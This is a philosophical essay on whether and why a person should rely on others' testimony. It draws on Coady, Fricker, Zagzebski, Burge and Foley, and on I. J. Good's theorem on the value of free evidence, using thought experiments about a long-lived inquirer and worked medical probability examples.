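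So the long-lived inquirer must still rely on other people to learn what is in their minds. Whether the superior being must too depends on what minds are, which is unsettled. If the state of a man's brain and body fixes everything about his mind, and someone clever enough could work out his mind from that state, then she can know his thoughts without asking, and we have to ask only because our instruments and mathematics are too weak. Some philosophers think that even a complete physical description would leave open what his pain feels like to him. If they are right, she would also need something like telepathy, and it isn't obvious that this is possible. She might feel a burn whenever he did, but it would be her own burn, and she would still have to establish that his felt like hers.

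A friend who asks him may be no better off than she is, though, because the friend hears "it burns" and has to assume that they both use the word for the same sensation. People are much better at telling each other which city they are thinking of, or when they plan to leave, but those are also the things that complete knowledge of the brain would most plausibly reveal. It might not reveal the exact feel of a pain, but people also find such things hardest to put into words. There may be something that a person could easily tell others and that nobody could ever work out without being told, but it is hard to give a clear example.

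### Names, borders and the day of the week

The day of the week, unlike the phase of the moon, depends on people counting days in sevens and agreeing on where the count has got to. In 2011 Samoa moved to the other side of the International Date Line and skipped Friday 30 December. Somebody living alone on a Samoan beach, who had correctly counted every sunrise, would have been a day behind from then on, and she could not have discovered her mistake by watching the sun for longer.

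An inquirer can also learn facts of this kind without relying on testimony, by watching people follow the convention. If she walks into town, finds the offices shut and hears everyone talking about how they will spend their Saturday, she doesn't have to treat any of them as an authority on the calendar. If she believes one stranger who says that it is Saturday, she is taking his word, and he may have lost count, but the whole town can't have lost count in the same way, because the shared count is what makes it Saturday. Similarly, a woman whose family has called her Ruth for thirty years knows her name from hearing them use it, and she would know it even if she had never believed anything they said.

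An inquirer can locate some borders by seeing where the customs officers stand and at which bridge the police turn back. In empty country, she may have to look up a treaty. The governments that sign a treaty are creating the border, not reporting where it already is, so the treaty isn't testimony about the border and she needn't wonder whether they were well informed. But she does need to know that this is the text they ratified, and if she wasn't in the room when they did so, she has to rely on other people's word.

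Conventions make the inquirer depend on what other people do, but much less on what they tell her. Without other people there would be no Wednesday for her to know about. She can learn any convention that the people around her still follow, though perhaps not its history. The superior being can observe what everybody does and needs no informant, but both of them have to understand the conversation in the street.

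### Whether an adult can push away the ladder

People learn to understand others largely by believing them. An adult points at an animal and says "dog", and the child takes his word for it. If she suspended judgement until she had confirmed that people call it a dog, she would have trouble learning the language she needs to ask them. Along with the words, she picks up categories, such as weeks, countries and diseases, that she could hardly have invented herself.

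The long-lived inquirer has ordinary human faculties, so presumably she learned to talk in this way too, but she may no longer rely on her teachers. A belief depends causally on testimony if the person would never have held it without being told. It depends epistemically on testimony if her justification for it still rests on someone's word. For example, a teacher tells a pupil that 17 is a prime number, and years later she divides it by every whole number from 2 to 16 and finds that none goes in exactly. She first believed it because he told her, but her justification no longer rests on his word.

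We can tell the two kinds of dependence apart by asking what would change if the speaker were a liar. Caraway (1994), reviewing Coady's book *Testimony*, mentions the logicians' point that attacking someone's character or credentials is not a fallacy when we are evaluating testimony rather than an argument. The teacher's dishonesty would be a good reason to doubt his bare statement that 17 is prime, but it has no bearing on the pupil's division. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction that the philosopher Tyler Burge makes about perception. A reader must see a written mathematical proof to follow it, but her eyesight is not part of what makes the proof convincing. Similarly, the pupil may need the word "prime" to do her division without needing to trust the person who taught it to her.

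Fricker asks whether an adult who has learned from testimony can later stop relying on it. Doing so is harder than the prime number example suggests, because much of what people count as plain observation rests partly on what others have told them. Fricker's examples include seeing a daughter's teacher, seeing that it is raining on Wednesday and seeing that one has arrived in Australia.

When a mother sees her daughter's teacher across the street, she sees for herself that a certain woman is there, but in most cases somebody has told her that this woman is the teacher. She can learn this first-hand by sitting at the back of the classroom for a morning. Someone else remembers that it rained on Wednesday. She got wet herself, but she didn't establish for herself that the day was Wednesday. Doing that takes a little more work. She can go into town, as the woman on the beach did, and keep her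 own count of the days from then on, which will stay correct as long as nobody changes the calendar.

A traveller who gets off an aeroplane and sees that she has arrived in Australia is relying on the pilot, the airport signs and whoever drew the maps. She may also be relying on what she was told as a child. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Plantinga imagines being five years old and believing his father, who tells him that Australia is a large country with a continent to itself. The long-lived inquirer can later check this for herself by sailing there by her own navigation, listening to what the inhabitants call the place, and walking round it. The coastal highway is about 14,500 kilometres long, so at twenty kilometres a day the walk would take her about two years.

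She could replace each piece of testimony in these examples, but not all of them at the same moment. While she is walking round Australia, she counts the days in a calendar she learned from her parents and works out distances with arithmetic she learned at school. When she later checks the arithmetic, she will be taking something else for granted. Perhaps this means that she never gets free of the ladder and only moves from one rung to another. But people are in the same position with their senses. Someone who doubts her eyes can touch the table, and if she then doubts her fingers she can look at them, and nobody thinks she ought to stop using both at once. If it is reasonable to test one's senses piecemeal, it seems reasonable to test what one learned as a child in the same way. (She also has to remember the results of her earlier checks, and trusting memory raises problems of its own.)

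She will probably still have the same concepts after all this checking. But she doesn't need to justify merely being able to think about weeks, because a concept isn't a belief. If a concept includes a theory, as the concept of a disease does, she can test the theory and change the concept if the theory is wrong.

So the long-lived inquirer depends on others for language as a child, which delays her but probably doesn't stop her. The superior being may never have been a child. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there couldn't be a language that only one person could ever understand, because nothing would distinguish that person's using a word correctly from merely thinking she had. Even if he was right, a solitary being might invent a language that others could have learned if there had been any. Only someone who thinks a mind can't have concepts without a community would say that the need for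 language would stop the superior being.

### Whether one person's observations could justify testimony

Reductionists need roughly this picture of an adult who gradually replaces what she was told, and Coady's *Testimony* (1992) is largely an attack on it. His objections about circular checking and lack of time don't apply to the long-lived inquirer, since she can check in person and has all the time she needs.

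She may not even need very much. James Van Cleve, a reductionist whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, reports that he has confirmed for himself the existence of the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal, along with thousands of humbler reports, such as that there was beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall. In his view, what matters is how many of one's checks came out right, not what proportion of one's beliefs one has checked. This is reasonable if the checked reports are representative of the rest. A customs officer who opens one crate in fifty can learn something about the others, but not if he opens only the small ones near the door. Jennifer Lackey shares Fricker's worry that testimony is too varied for such sampling, since it covers both Greece 2,500 years ago and what is in the next room.

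Here the long-lived inquirer has an advantage over Van Cleve, because she can check a thousand statements drawn at random from a good library. If she could check them all, the share that proved true would very probably be within about three percentage points of the share in the whole library. But some will be about what a dead person said or felt, and she will have to set those aside. She will then have excellent evidence about the accuracy of the writers whose statements she could have verified anyway, and will have to assume that the others were as careful. This may be a fair assumption for historians who write about both kinds of thing, but she still has to make it about the statements for which she depends on them.

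Coady's deeper argument does not depend on how much anyone can check. He argues that we couldn't have a public language unless testimony were reliable, and we plainly have one. *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a Metanexus review essay on his book, calls this a transcendental argument, meaning an argument that something must be true because something else we have would be impossible without it.

Coady asks us to imagine a community of Martians whose reports never match the facts. If each of us had to discover by observation that testimony is reliable, as Hume's account implies, then an observer should be able to discover that these Martians are always wrong. But she would first have to know what they were saying. Suppose she thinks that a certain Martian sentence means "there is a tree in the garden". Her evidence would normally be that Martians say it when there is a tree in the garden, and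 by hypothesis they don't. She then has no reason to translate it that way, or to think that the Martians are making reports at all. A Martian child would have the same problem, since the adults would never use a word in the presence of the thing it stood for. He concludes that where a practice of giving testimony exists, a good deal of the testimony must be true, so its general reliability can't be something each person has to find out by comparing reports with facts.

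The argument seems right that testimony could not fail completely, but it doesn't show that testimony is reliable on any particular subject. The Martians could speak accurately about trees and gardens and say only false things about their ancestors. A child could learn the whole language from the remarks about trees and then believe every falsehood she heard about her great-grandfather. Human communities have sometimes come close to this.

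A reductionist can also accept the argument and use it to support her own view. Tomoji Shogenji, whose reply the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, agrees for the sake of argument that people couldn't interpret one another unless testimony were generally credible. He points out that a child who has learned to interpret what people say must have had some experience that supports her interpretations. If Coady is right, the same experience also supports the belief that people generally speak truly. So by the time she can understand testimony, she has first-hand grounds for trusting it, and she keeps acquiring more. Whenever she acts on something she was told and finds what she expected, she gets a little more support for the belief that people are generally truthful, even though she never set out to test it.

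Jack Lyons gave a different reply in 1997, arguing that Coady treats the reductionist as a kind of behaviourist, who may only count how often certain sentences turn up alongside certain facts. But people can also use the many things they know about psychology that they didn't learn from anyone's say-so. A child can notice that people with their eyes open usually know what is in front of them, and that they rarely go to any trouble without a reason. If she sees a man running indoors with a newspaper over his head, she infers that it is raining. If he tells her that it is raining, she can make much the same inference, provided she also considers that he has no obvious motive to deceive her.

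These replies seem to me to be enough for adult inquirers, but less convincing for small children. Van Cleve accepts that children at first believe nearly everything they hear, and says that these beliefs are justified only in a practical sense. Even so, the beliefs can help children reach justified ones later. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* goes further in defending Hume, arguing that Coady misreads him and that Hume's conception of testimony is better than Coady's.

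### Living without testimonial knowledge

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute take it for granted that people learn things from testimony, and disagree only about how. Keren (2024), in *On Living the Testimonial Sceptic's Life*, objects that they have no right to assume this without argument. He distinguishes scepticism about testimonial justification, the view that nobody is ever justified in believing something because someone said it, from scepticism about testimonial knowledge, the view that nobody ever comes to know something that way. He argues that even if we may dismiss the first view without argument, we may not do the same with the second.

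People usually dismiss a sceptic on the grounds that nobody could live as she recommends. That seems a fair complaint against someone who denies that testimony can justify belief. If a cardiologist's diagnosis gives his patient no reason to believe that she has premature contractions, she might as well choose her treatment by tossing a coin. But a patient who only denies that she knows the diagnosis is right can still think it very probable, take the drug and turn up for her next appointment. She will say "my doctor thinks so" where other people would say "I know". Augustine's remark that we could do nothing unless we believed what others told us is no objection to her, because she does believe them. Locke called such beliefs probable opinion, and he apparently had no trouble living with that view.

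Keren also rejects the reply, associated with G. E. Moore, that common sense is more certain than any sceptical argument. The reply still has some force here, since most people would say that they know their date of birth, and would be surer of it than of any theory of knowledge. Another reason for ignoring the sceptic might be that people couldn't keep track of which of their beliefs came from others. Keren rejects this too, pointing out that some languages mark the difference in their grammar. Turkish speakers, for example, use one past-tense ending for events they witnessed and another for events they heard about or inferred. This is good evidence that people can keep track of their sources while speaking, but weaker evidence that they can do so for a lifetime, since few adults could tell you who first told them that Paris is in France.

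Keren needs to show only that the sceptic deserves an answer, not that she is right. If she is right, however, the loss of knowledge may be hard to confine to testimony. The traveller at the airport would know that she was standing on warm tarmac, but not that she was in Australia, and the woman who remembers getting wet would know that it had rained, but not on which day. Keren maintains that scepticism about testimonial knowledge does not lead to the more general kinds of scepticism that philosophers feel free to dismiss. He may well be right, since neither woman has any new reason to doubt her senses. But both would know much less than they thought, and the long-lived inquirer would have a stronger reason than curiosity to sail to Australia and see it for herself.

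Even with that motive, she could not find out for herself how many encores there were last night, or what people privately thought if they died before she could study them. This would remain true after she had rebuilt her language, calendar and geography from her own observations. The superior being could count the encores if we gave her access to the past. To keep the premise that she loses no knowledge by refusing everyone's word, we must also let her see into other people's minds, or suppose that she could learn everything in their minds by examining their brains. Otherwise, she may know how many encores there were and still have to ask whether her friend enjoyed them.

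## Whether trusting oneself commits one to trusting others

In year 40 the long-lived inquirer saw for herself that the cameras were straight, wrote it down, and later forgot the details. Elizabeth Fricker has asked whether a self-reliant person may trust her own diary. Strictly speaking she may, since she established what it records with her own faculties. But the inquirer took up physics because she wanted to see for herself, and in year 280 she can see only her note that the cameras were straight.

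Even someone who believed only what she had established at a single sitting would have to rely on her memory. By page nine of a proof, a mathematician is relying on a result from page two without going through its proof again. Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, recalls that Descartes thought long deductions more subject to error than simple insights, but still counted their conclusions as demonstrated. Burge agrees, and thinks that such knowledge is also a priori, meaning that it doesn't rest on observation. It would be hard to see how it could be a priori if the mathematician had to add the premise "I remember proving this earlier", which is an observation about her own past. Burge argues that she doesn't have to, because memory preserves the earlier result together with its justification, without adding a premise.

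Burge thinks testimony can pass justification from one person to another, much as memory preserves it within one person. Like other non-reductionists, he thinks a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it, and that she can even get a priori knowledge of a theorem from her teacher. If Burge is right, a person who reads someone else's proof is in much the same position as a person who relies on an earlier page of her own, and an inquirer who accepts her own earlier work has little reason to reject other people's.

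In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997), Christensen and Kornblith replied to Burge that people reconstruct what they remember rather than simply retrieve it, so every inference that takes time depends partly on experience. *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation* defends Burge by suggesting that a later thought can pick up an earlier one much as "it" picks up a noun from the previous sentence. If memory preserves what we have worked out in this way, the comparison with testimony has limits.

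### The detective's diary

Barnett argues in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* that a diary is like testimony but memory is not. In his example, a detective examines his clues, concludes that Professor Plum committed the murder, and later tells the chief of police so without recalling the clues. Whether the detective is justified still depends on how good the clues were. The chief doesn't know the clues, so he needs his own reasons to trust the detective. Years later, when the detective has forgotten the whole case, he reads in his old diary that Plum did it. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the same position as the chief.

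His argument starts with two witnesses, Sherlock, who has good reasons for what he says, and Clouseau, who has bad ones. The hearer has no evidence that favours either man, so it would be plainly irrational for her to believe one and not the other. Yet some philosophers hold that a speaker's justification passes to the hearer along with his belief, which implies that she should believe Sherlock and suspend judgement about what Clouseau says.

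The same goes for entries in a notebook. Suppose the inquirer aligned the east camera carefully and the west camera carelessly, and wrote only that both were straight. Once she has forgotten how she aligned them, she can't reasonably believe one entry and doubt the other. If she remembered everything, she could, because she would still have access to her bad reasons for thinking the west camera was straight and could give up that belief on reflection.

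Barnett's claim about memory is meant for easy cases like this last one, in which the person still has her reasons even if she isn't thinking about them. After 240 years, the inquirer probably no longer has hers. If she remembers only that the cameras were straight, and not how she found out, she seems closer to the detective with his diary than to the detective reporting to his chief. By the end of a long inquiry, she will hold many of her beliefs this way, remembering the conclusion but not how she reached it.

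She does have one advantage over the chief. Foley, in *Self-Trust and the Authority of Others*, separates whether a speaker believes what he says from how reliable his beliefs are, and she has almost no reason to doubt that she believed what she wrote in a private notebook. People do sometimes try to fool their later selves, for example by setting the kitchen clock ten minutes fast, and a diarist who hopes for readers may make herself look better in her account of a quarrel. But an inquirer who wants to know how long charmed particles live has no motive for lying to herself about her cameras.

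She still has to ask how reliable her younger self was, but if she misunderstood the technique in year 40 and still does, the entry will look fine to her. Although a colleague might lie to her, he might also notice the mistake.

If someone asks her why she trusts the notebook, she can say that the woman who wrote it had good eyesight, was well enough trained, and took care. All of this may be true of the colleague too. If he has no motive to deceive her and she still trusts the notebook but not him, she seems to be treating the fact that she wrote it as evidence that the cameras were straight.

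### Testing one's faculties with one's faculties

Even if the inquirer threw the notebook away and believed only what she can now see and work out, she would still be trusting her eyes and her reasoning. Zagzebski points out that we can check one faculty against another, but we can't check all of them together, because any check relies on at least one of them. For example, an inquirer who tests her eyesight against a ruler needs her eyesight to read the ruler.

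Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity. Anyone who argues "my faculties have mostly been right, so they are reliable" has to rely on those faculties to reach the premise and draw the conclusion, so she can't use the argument to find out whether they are reliable. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. In the most famous example, Descartes used what he clearly and distinctly perceived to prove that a good God exists, and then used God's goodness to guarantee that such perceptions are true.

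Fricker thinks the point is indisputable for the faculties every argument needs, namely the ability to recognise an obvious truth or valid step and the short-term memory that holds the steps together. It is less certain for the senses, because the idea of proving perception reliable by pure reasoning isn't incoherent. But she accepts that nobody can give a non-circular proof that any of our faculties is reliable.

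Unlimited time and money make no difference here, because even after a thousand years of checking, the long-lived inquirer will still be relying on the same faculties. The checks do have some value, since beliefs often fail them. A woman who hears rain, looks out of the window and sees her neighbour's sprinkler has corrected a mistake. But if something deceived all her faculties consistently, her false beliefs would pass every check.

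Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), defends self-trust without trying to remove the circularity. On his view, a belief is rational if it would survive the believer's own criticism on reflection, given that she wants her beliefs to be accurate and comprehensive. Fricker adds an account of why the believer may use her faculties at all. Anyone who wants to have beliefs must use them, and nobody can have a duty to avoid the unavoidable. Fricker acknowledges that this is a weak permission. She also thinks Foley worries too little that reflection might go badly. He responds to psychologists' findings that people are prone to certain fallacies by concluding only that we must and can learn to do better.

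The superior being seems to be in the same position. Even if she has never made a mistake, she would have to rely on her memory to learn this from her record. Zagzebski derives the lack of a non-circular test from the assumption that the beliefs we form using our faculties can be mistaken, so a being who could not be mistaken might escape the problem. But she would have to use her own faculties to discover that she could not be mistaken. So even someone who takes nobody else's word for anything begins by trusting something she can't independently check.

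### The argument from self-trust

Foley and Zagzebski argue that if we are entitled to this trust in ourselves, consistency requires us to extend some of it to other people. Their arguments differ in detail, but they share roughly this form:

1. I rely on my own faculties, and may reasonably do so, although I have no non-circular proof that they are reliable.
2. By using them, I learn that other people have faculties like mine.
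3. I have no reason to think that mine are more reliable overall than theirs.
4. It is inconsistent to treat relevantly similar cases differently.
5. So I should also trust other people's faculties, unless I have a particular reason not to.

Foley supports the comparison between oneself and others with two facts: people have broadly similar intellectual equipment, and they absorb most of their concepts and many of their beliefs from the same parents, teachers and neighbours. He infers from the second fact that if my beliefs are mostly true, those people's beliefs must be too. Zagzebski objects that even if I am reliable and got 90 per cent of my beliefs from a certain group, its members may not be reliable, because they may have passed on only the more accurate part of what they believed. For example, a grandfather who is right about mushrooms and wrong about everything else can raise a reliable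 grandchild if he talks only about mushrooms. She therefore bases her own argument on the similarity of people's faculties.

Zagzebski directs this argument against extreme epistemic egoists and two milder kinds. "Strong" egoists, who correspond to the "standard" egoists of her other work, will believe people they have found to be reliable but think they have no obligation to. Weak egoists accept that obligation.

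| Position | What another person's belief counts for |
|---|---|
| Extreme egoism (Foley's "egotism") | Nothing |
| Standard egoism (Foley's "egoism") | She may rely on it if she has evidence that he is reliable |
| Weak egoism | She must take it into account if she has such evidence, and may otherwise ignore it |
| Universalism | It gives her a reason to believe the same, even if she knows nothing about him |

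Zagzebski tries to move the egoist down this table one row at a time. She assumes that the egoist cares about the truth and is only being cautious. An extreme egoist who looks around will find that some people are usually right, in the same way as she finds that grass grows. Her own faculties then tell her that she may trust those people, which makes her a standard egoist. If she goes on refusing to believe one of them, she needs a reason, and sometimes she has one, such as a conflict with something she already believes. Where she has none, her own faculties tell her that she ought to trust him, and she has become a weak egoist. (Whether his belief should then replace her own reasons, as defenders of pre-emption hold, is a further question.)

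Only the last step depends on self-trust. The weak egoist still asks for evidence before she trusts anybody else. But she trusts herself when she is careful, and she had to do so before she had any evidence that being careful worked, because collecting that evidence required care. Zagzebski thinks that if other people are equally careful, have similar abilities and are as well placed, the egoist has no rational basis for demanding evidence about them that she never demanded about herself.

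Zagzebski also argues from admiration. If I admire the way someone weighs evidence more than my own way, and I trust my admiration, I am committed to trusting him more than myself, perhaps without any record of his results. This argument seems riskier. Zagzebski grants that our emotions tend to be exaggerated, and audiences have often admired confident lecturers who turned out to be wrong.

### Fricker's rickety bridge

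Fricker calls the argument from self-trust tempting but thinks it fails. She distinguishes two versions. One starts from my belief that I am reliable, and the other starts only from the fact that I rely on myself.

She accepts part of the first version. If certain features explain why I am reliable, other people with those features are very probably reliable too. But I have to find out by observation what the features are and who has them, and I might discover that I am alone or that everyone around me is hopelessly unreliable.

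Fricker thinks that what people share in the actual world is too basic to support much trust. Ordinary eyes and brains make almost everyone reliable about whether there is a table in the room, but people rarely tell one another such things. We want to know what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value, and reliability on those questions depends on training, care and having been in the right place. Shared schooling may sometimes be a good reason for trust, if I know that my old school taught chemistry well. But that would be a reason to trust people who went to my school, not strangers in general.

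I also don't usually need to compare other people with myself to trust them. Fricker says she can trust her doctor because she knows the doctor went to an excellent medical school, although Fricker didn't go there and can't diagnose anything herself. If we could only infer that people are reliable from their similarity to us, we would have the most trouble trusting the people we most need to consult, because they know things we don't.

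The second version appeals directly to the rule that we should treat like cases alike. Fricker illustrates it with a teacher who finds that several children have stolen from the stationery cupboard. The teacher may be unsure whether the offence deserves more than a reprimand, but if she punishes one child, to be fair she must punish the others. Similarly, even if I am unsure whether human faculties are reliable, I might have to trust other people's if I trust my own.

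Fricker objects that we trust ourselves only because we can't avoid it. She imagines someone who is fleeing a predator and comes to a ravine that he can cross only by a rotten-looking bridge. Even if he gets across safely, he can consistently refuse to use other rotten-looking bridges later, when nothing is chasing him. Similarly, we can often do without other people's faculties, even though we have to rely on our own.

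A defender of Zagzebski could reply that few people treat their faculties as a rotten bridge. They use them confidently every day, and someone who had crossed a bridge for years but refused to cross a neighbour's identical one would owe the neighbour an explanation. This reply is fair, but it changes the argument, because the years of crossings are evidence that bridges of that kind hold, and Fricker accepts that people can trust one another on evidence.

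The long-lived inquirer can't avoid using her present eyes and reasoning, but she can avoid relying on the notebook entry from year 40, because she has time to align the cameras again. If trust without evidence is excused only when it is unavoidable, she needs evidence that her old entries are usually right, and she can get the same sort of evidence about a colleague's. So on Fricker's view too, having written an entry herself isn't enough reason to trust it over his.

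Fricker suspects that the appeal to consistency gets some of its force from a moral idea. I may accept chocolate on some days and refuse it on others for no reason, but the teacher must treat the children alike because she owes each of them fairness. Perhaps we likewise owe other people the respect of presuming them reliable until we learn otherwise. Fricker thinks this is the best case for universalism, but rejects it because a reason to believe something has to bear on whether it is true. If a stranger tells me the museum is on the left, he is no more likely to be right because doubting him would be rude. I can show him respect by listening carefully and being willing to reconsider.

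### How much trust the argument yields

Even if the argument succeeds, it may not require much. Under Zagzebski's universalism, another person's belief always gives me some reason to share it, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. Charity Anderson, whose criticism Zagzebski discusses in her 2014 article, observes that this principle is weak and worries that it will rarely change what anybody believes. We owe more trust to people who form their beliefs conscientiously, but Anderson adds that most people are not conscientious most of the time.

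Zagzebski replies that she takes no position on how often a universalist and an egoist would believe different things. She cares more about the difference in their attitudes. A universalist treats other people as innocent until proven guilty, whereas a standard egoist asks them to demonstrate their innocence and an extreme egoist presumes them guilty. She thinks the universalist's attitude makes us humbler and more realistic about our own defects. She may well be right, but Anderson could accept this and still say that the principle leaves most of our beliefs unchanged.

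There is a better reply in Zagzebski's 2013 paper, where she says that a belief deserves more trust when large numbers of people have reached it independently. Suppose that a stranger is only twice as likely to tell me something if it is true as if it is false, and that I start out thinking it has a one in a hundred chance of being true. One stranger's word raises the chance to about 2 per cent, which will hardly ever matter. If ten strangers tell me the same thing, and each found out separately, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. If they all heard it from the same man, I am back to roughly 2 per cent. So weak trust can add up to a great deal, although in practice it is often hard to know whether people reached their opinions separately. (Zagzebski herself thinks that trust gives us a different kind of reason from evidence, and that the two don't simply add together, so she might not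 want the arithmetic.)

### An inquirer without equals

Centuries of study don't exempt the long-lived inquirer from the argument. They have made her better than her neighbours at particle physics, but not at everyday tasks like counting the encores at a concert. Her fellow physicists have had similar training, and she knows from correcting her own mistakes how often someone with her abilities goes wrong.

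The second premise is false for the superior being, because other people's faculties are not like hers. Fricker notes that an egotist could treat like cases alike and still trust nobody, if she insisted that everyone she had met was her inferior. She would have to admit, though, that she should trust an equal if she ever found one. The belief that everyone she has met is her inferior would probably be preposterous for a human being, but it is correct for the superior being, so consistency gives her no reason to trust us.

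She could still have other reasons to trust people. A customs officer relies on a sniffer dog because he has seen what it finds, though he lacks its sense of smell. If there is anything the superior being can't discover for herself, such as whether her friend enjoyed the concert, she can believe him on the basis of his record on such things. The evidence that Fricker wants us to have before we trust one another doesn't require the speaker to be like the hearer, so it can give her a reason to trust others even though the argument from self-trust can't.

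## What an expert's word is worth to someone who could check

The long-lived inquirer could learn to read her own heart tracing in ten years, but she has to decide this month whether to take the drug her cardiologist recommends. Under Fricker's principle of deferential acceptance, she may take his word if she recognises that he is sincere, competent and better placed than she is, and that nobody equally qualified contradicts him.

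These conditions all compare what two people are in a position to know today, so the fact that she will be able to check in ten years is no reason to refuse his word now. But once she can read a tracing as well as he can, he is no longer better placed to know, and she is no longer entitled to believe him simply on trust.

Hardwig thinks it would be irrational for her to refuse to defer in the meantime. She can put objections to the cardiologist, but only someone with his training can judge whether they are any good. She may therefore have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. Even if she can't tell the best cardiologist in town from the second best, she should prefer either one's opinion to her own. Hardwig thinks people who tried to be self-reliant about everything would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

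Hardwig allows that a layperson may refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer, is covering for his colleagues or won't admit a mistake. He notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test his arguments and will find him out. So the inquirer has to ask in her first year of study whether a drug company pays her cardiologist, but by her tenth she can read the drug trials and worry less about who pays him.

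Hardwig also grants that a layperson has no good way to decide between experts who disagree. She must suspend belief or, if she can't, settle the matter on grounds she admits aren't rational. This seems too pessimistic in the case of a patient, who has to choose a treatment but doesn't have to form an opinion. If two cardiologists disagree about whether she needs a drug, and the drug is mild but the untreated condition can be dangerous, she can reasonably take it without deciding which of them is right.

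She can also keep studying after she has deferred. Matheson (2022) points out in *Why Think for Yourself?* that the opposite of thinking for oneself is mere deference, not dependence, so she can take the tablet and read the textbook on the same evening.

### Whether she may ignore free advice

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that if an ideal reasoner can look at some evidence free of charge before making a choice, the expected value of looking first is never lower than that of choosing straight away. This makes it hard for the inquirer to justify not asking the cardiologist, though she might prefer to form her own opinion before hearing anyone else's.

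The theorem answered a question A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier, which was why everyone prefers a probability based on more evidence when one based on less can be correct relative to that evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that several people had an answer before Good did. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a two-page note that stayed unpublished until long after his death, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave two related arguments in 1931. She imagines a card that has just been drawn from a full pack and is lying face down on a table. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13. A closer look shows a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king. Both figures are correct given the evidence they are based on, but anyone about to bet on the card would want the second.

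Of every thousand patients seen by the doctor whose accuracy we estimated earlier, a hundred had the condition. He told ninety of them, and forty-five healthy patients, that they had it. Suppose that treatment is worth 10 points to a patient who has the condition, and that a healthy patient loses 4 points from its side effects.

| Policy | Total value for a thousand patients |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the treatment | 0 |
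| Everybody takes it | 1,000 − 3,600 = −2,600 |
| Those who hear the diagnosis take it | 900 − 180 = 720 |

A patient who doesn't ask the doctor does best to refuse the treatment. She gains 0.72 points on average if she asks him and acts on his answer.

The proof generalises a simple thought. Someone who has heard the answer can still do whatever she would have done without it, so having the answer can't lower her prospects. It raises them if some possible answer would lead her to do something better. To put this in symbols, let f(j, k) be the probability of getting answer k multiplied by the expected value of doing act j given that answer. A person who hears the answer before choosing can expect

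Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k),

because she picks the best act for each answer separately. A person who chooses first has to pick one act for all the answers, and can expect only

maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The first quantity is never smaller than the second. They are equal when the same act is best whatever the answer is. For example, if the side effects subtract only a tenth of a point, every patient should take the treatment whatever the doctor says, so asking him neither helps nor harms.

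The result is about what a person can expect before she asks, and any particular answer may still mislead her. Forty-five healthy patients in every thousand suffer side effects because they listened to this doctor. They were still right to ask him, just as someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may have been right to trust the forecast.

Good also assumed that the reasoner has consistent preferences and revises her probabilities correctly, that asking is really free, and that asking doesn't change the facts she is asking about. Having unlimited time removes the most common excuse for not listening to experts, which is that listening takes time and so isn't really free.

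She might have other excuses. She may know that she is easily impressed by a confident manner, in which case she isn't an ideal reasoner and may do better to avoid confident people. Or she may want to solve the problem herself, like Edward with his Sudoku, though she probably wouldn't risk her heart for that. The best excuse is that hearing the answer could bias her own investigation. Richard Feynman told students in 1974 that after Robert Millikan published a slightly low figure for the charge of the electron, later physicists' figures rose only gradually. When they got a number far above Millikan's, they looked for a mistake, and when they got one close to his, they looked less hard. Some physicists now guard against this by hiding the result from themselves until they have finished the analysis. The inquirer could similarly ask the library to keep its figures in a sealed envelope until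 she has finished, but she would still have reason to open it then.

Good considered whether his theorem applies to evidence a person already has, as well as to new observations. He suggested treating such evidence as a record, and consulting the record as a further observation, which is worth making if it takes almost no time or resources. The theorem applies equally whether the record is the inquirer's own notebook or the cardiologist's file.

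### A second judge

After ten years, the inquirer reads tracings as well as the cardiologist does, so under Fricker's principle she may no longer take his word on trust. But the principle covers only cases in which a hearer believes something just because the speaker says so. His opinion can still count as evidence alongside her own.

An expert's word can be valuable even to someone who could check for herself. Suppose that before anyone looks at a tracing, it is equally likely to show the condition or not, and that she and the cardiologist each read such tracings correctly 95 per cent of the time. Her own reading gives odds of 19 to 1 that she is right. If he reads it independently and agrees, the odds rise to 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, and her chance of being wrong falls from one in 20 to one in 362. If he disagrees, the two readings cancel out and she is back to even odds, which is also useful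 to know before she decides about the drug.

We can multiply the odds only if his mistakes are independent of hers, so that he is still right in nineteen out of twenty of the cases she gets wrong. If they learned from the same bad textbook and always make the same mistakes, he would agree with her whether or not she was right, so the figure stays at 95 per cent. Most real colleagues fall somewhere in between. If he repeats half of her mistakes, they are both right on 92.5 per cent of tracings and both wrong on 2.5 per cent. When they agree, the odds that they are right are then 37 to 1, a probability of about 97.4 per cent.

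She could act as her own second judge by rereading the tracing every week, but how much this helps depends on why she makes mistakes. Suppose that three of every hundred readings go wrong because of slips, such as miscounting the squares on the paper, and two because she has misunderstood what a certain pattern means. If she reads each tracing a thousand times and goes with the majority, the slips will practically disappear, but she will still misunderstand the pattern every time. She can therefore never get past 98 per cent, or odds of 49 to 1, on her own, while an independent colleague who reads the tracing once can take her to 361 to 1.

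She does better if she changes her method. She can learn to examine hearts with ultrasound, or wear a monitor for a month, and whatever she misunderstood about the tracing may not affect the new results. With enough different methods, she might get as much independence from herself as she would from a colleague. But some mistakes come from the person and not from the method. If she badly wants to be healthy, she may be inclined to read every kind of result in a hopeful way, and the cardiologist presumably cares less. (No series of checks will take her outside her own faculties altogether, since she needs them to carry out the checks.)

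She also has to find out how independent the colleague is. Their backgrounds may not tell her, since two cardiologists from different countries may have trained with the same professor, and two who trained in the same hospital may often disagree. The long-lived inquirer can investigate this by comparing the two doctors' past mistakes. Most patients can't, so when a second doctor agrees with the first, they don't know whether to be nearly certain or no surer than before.

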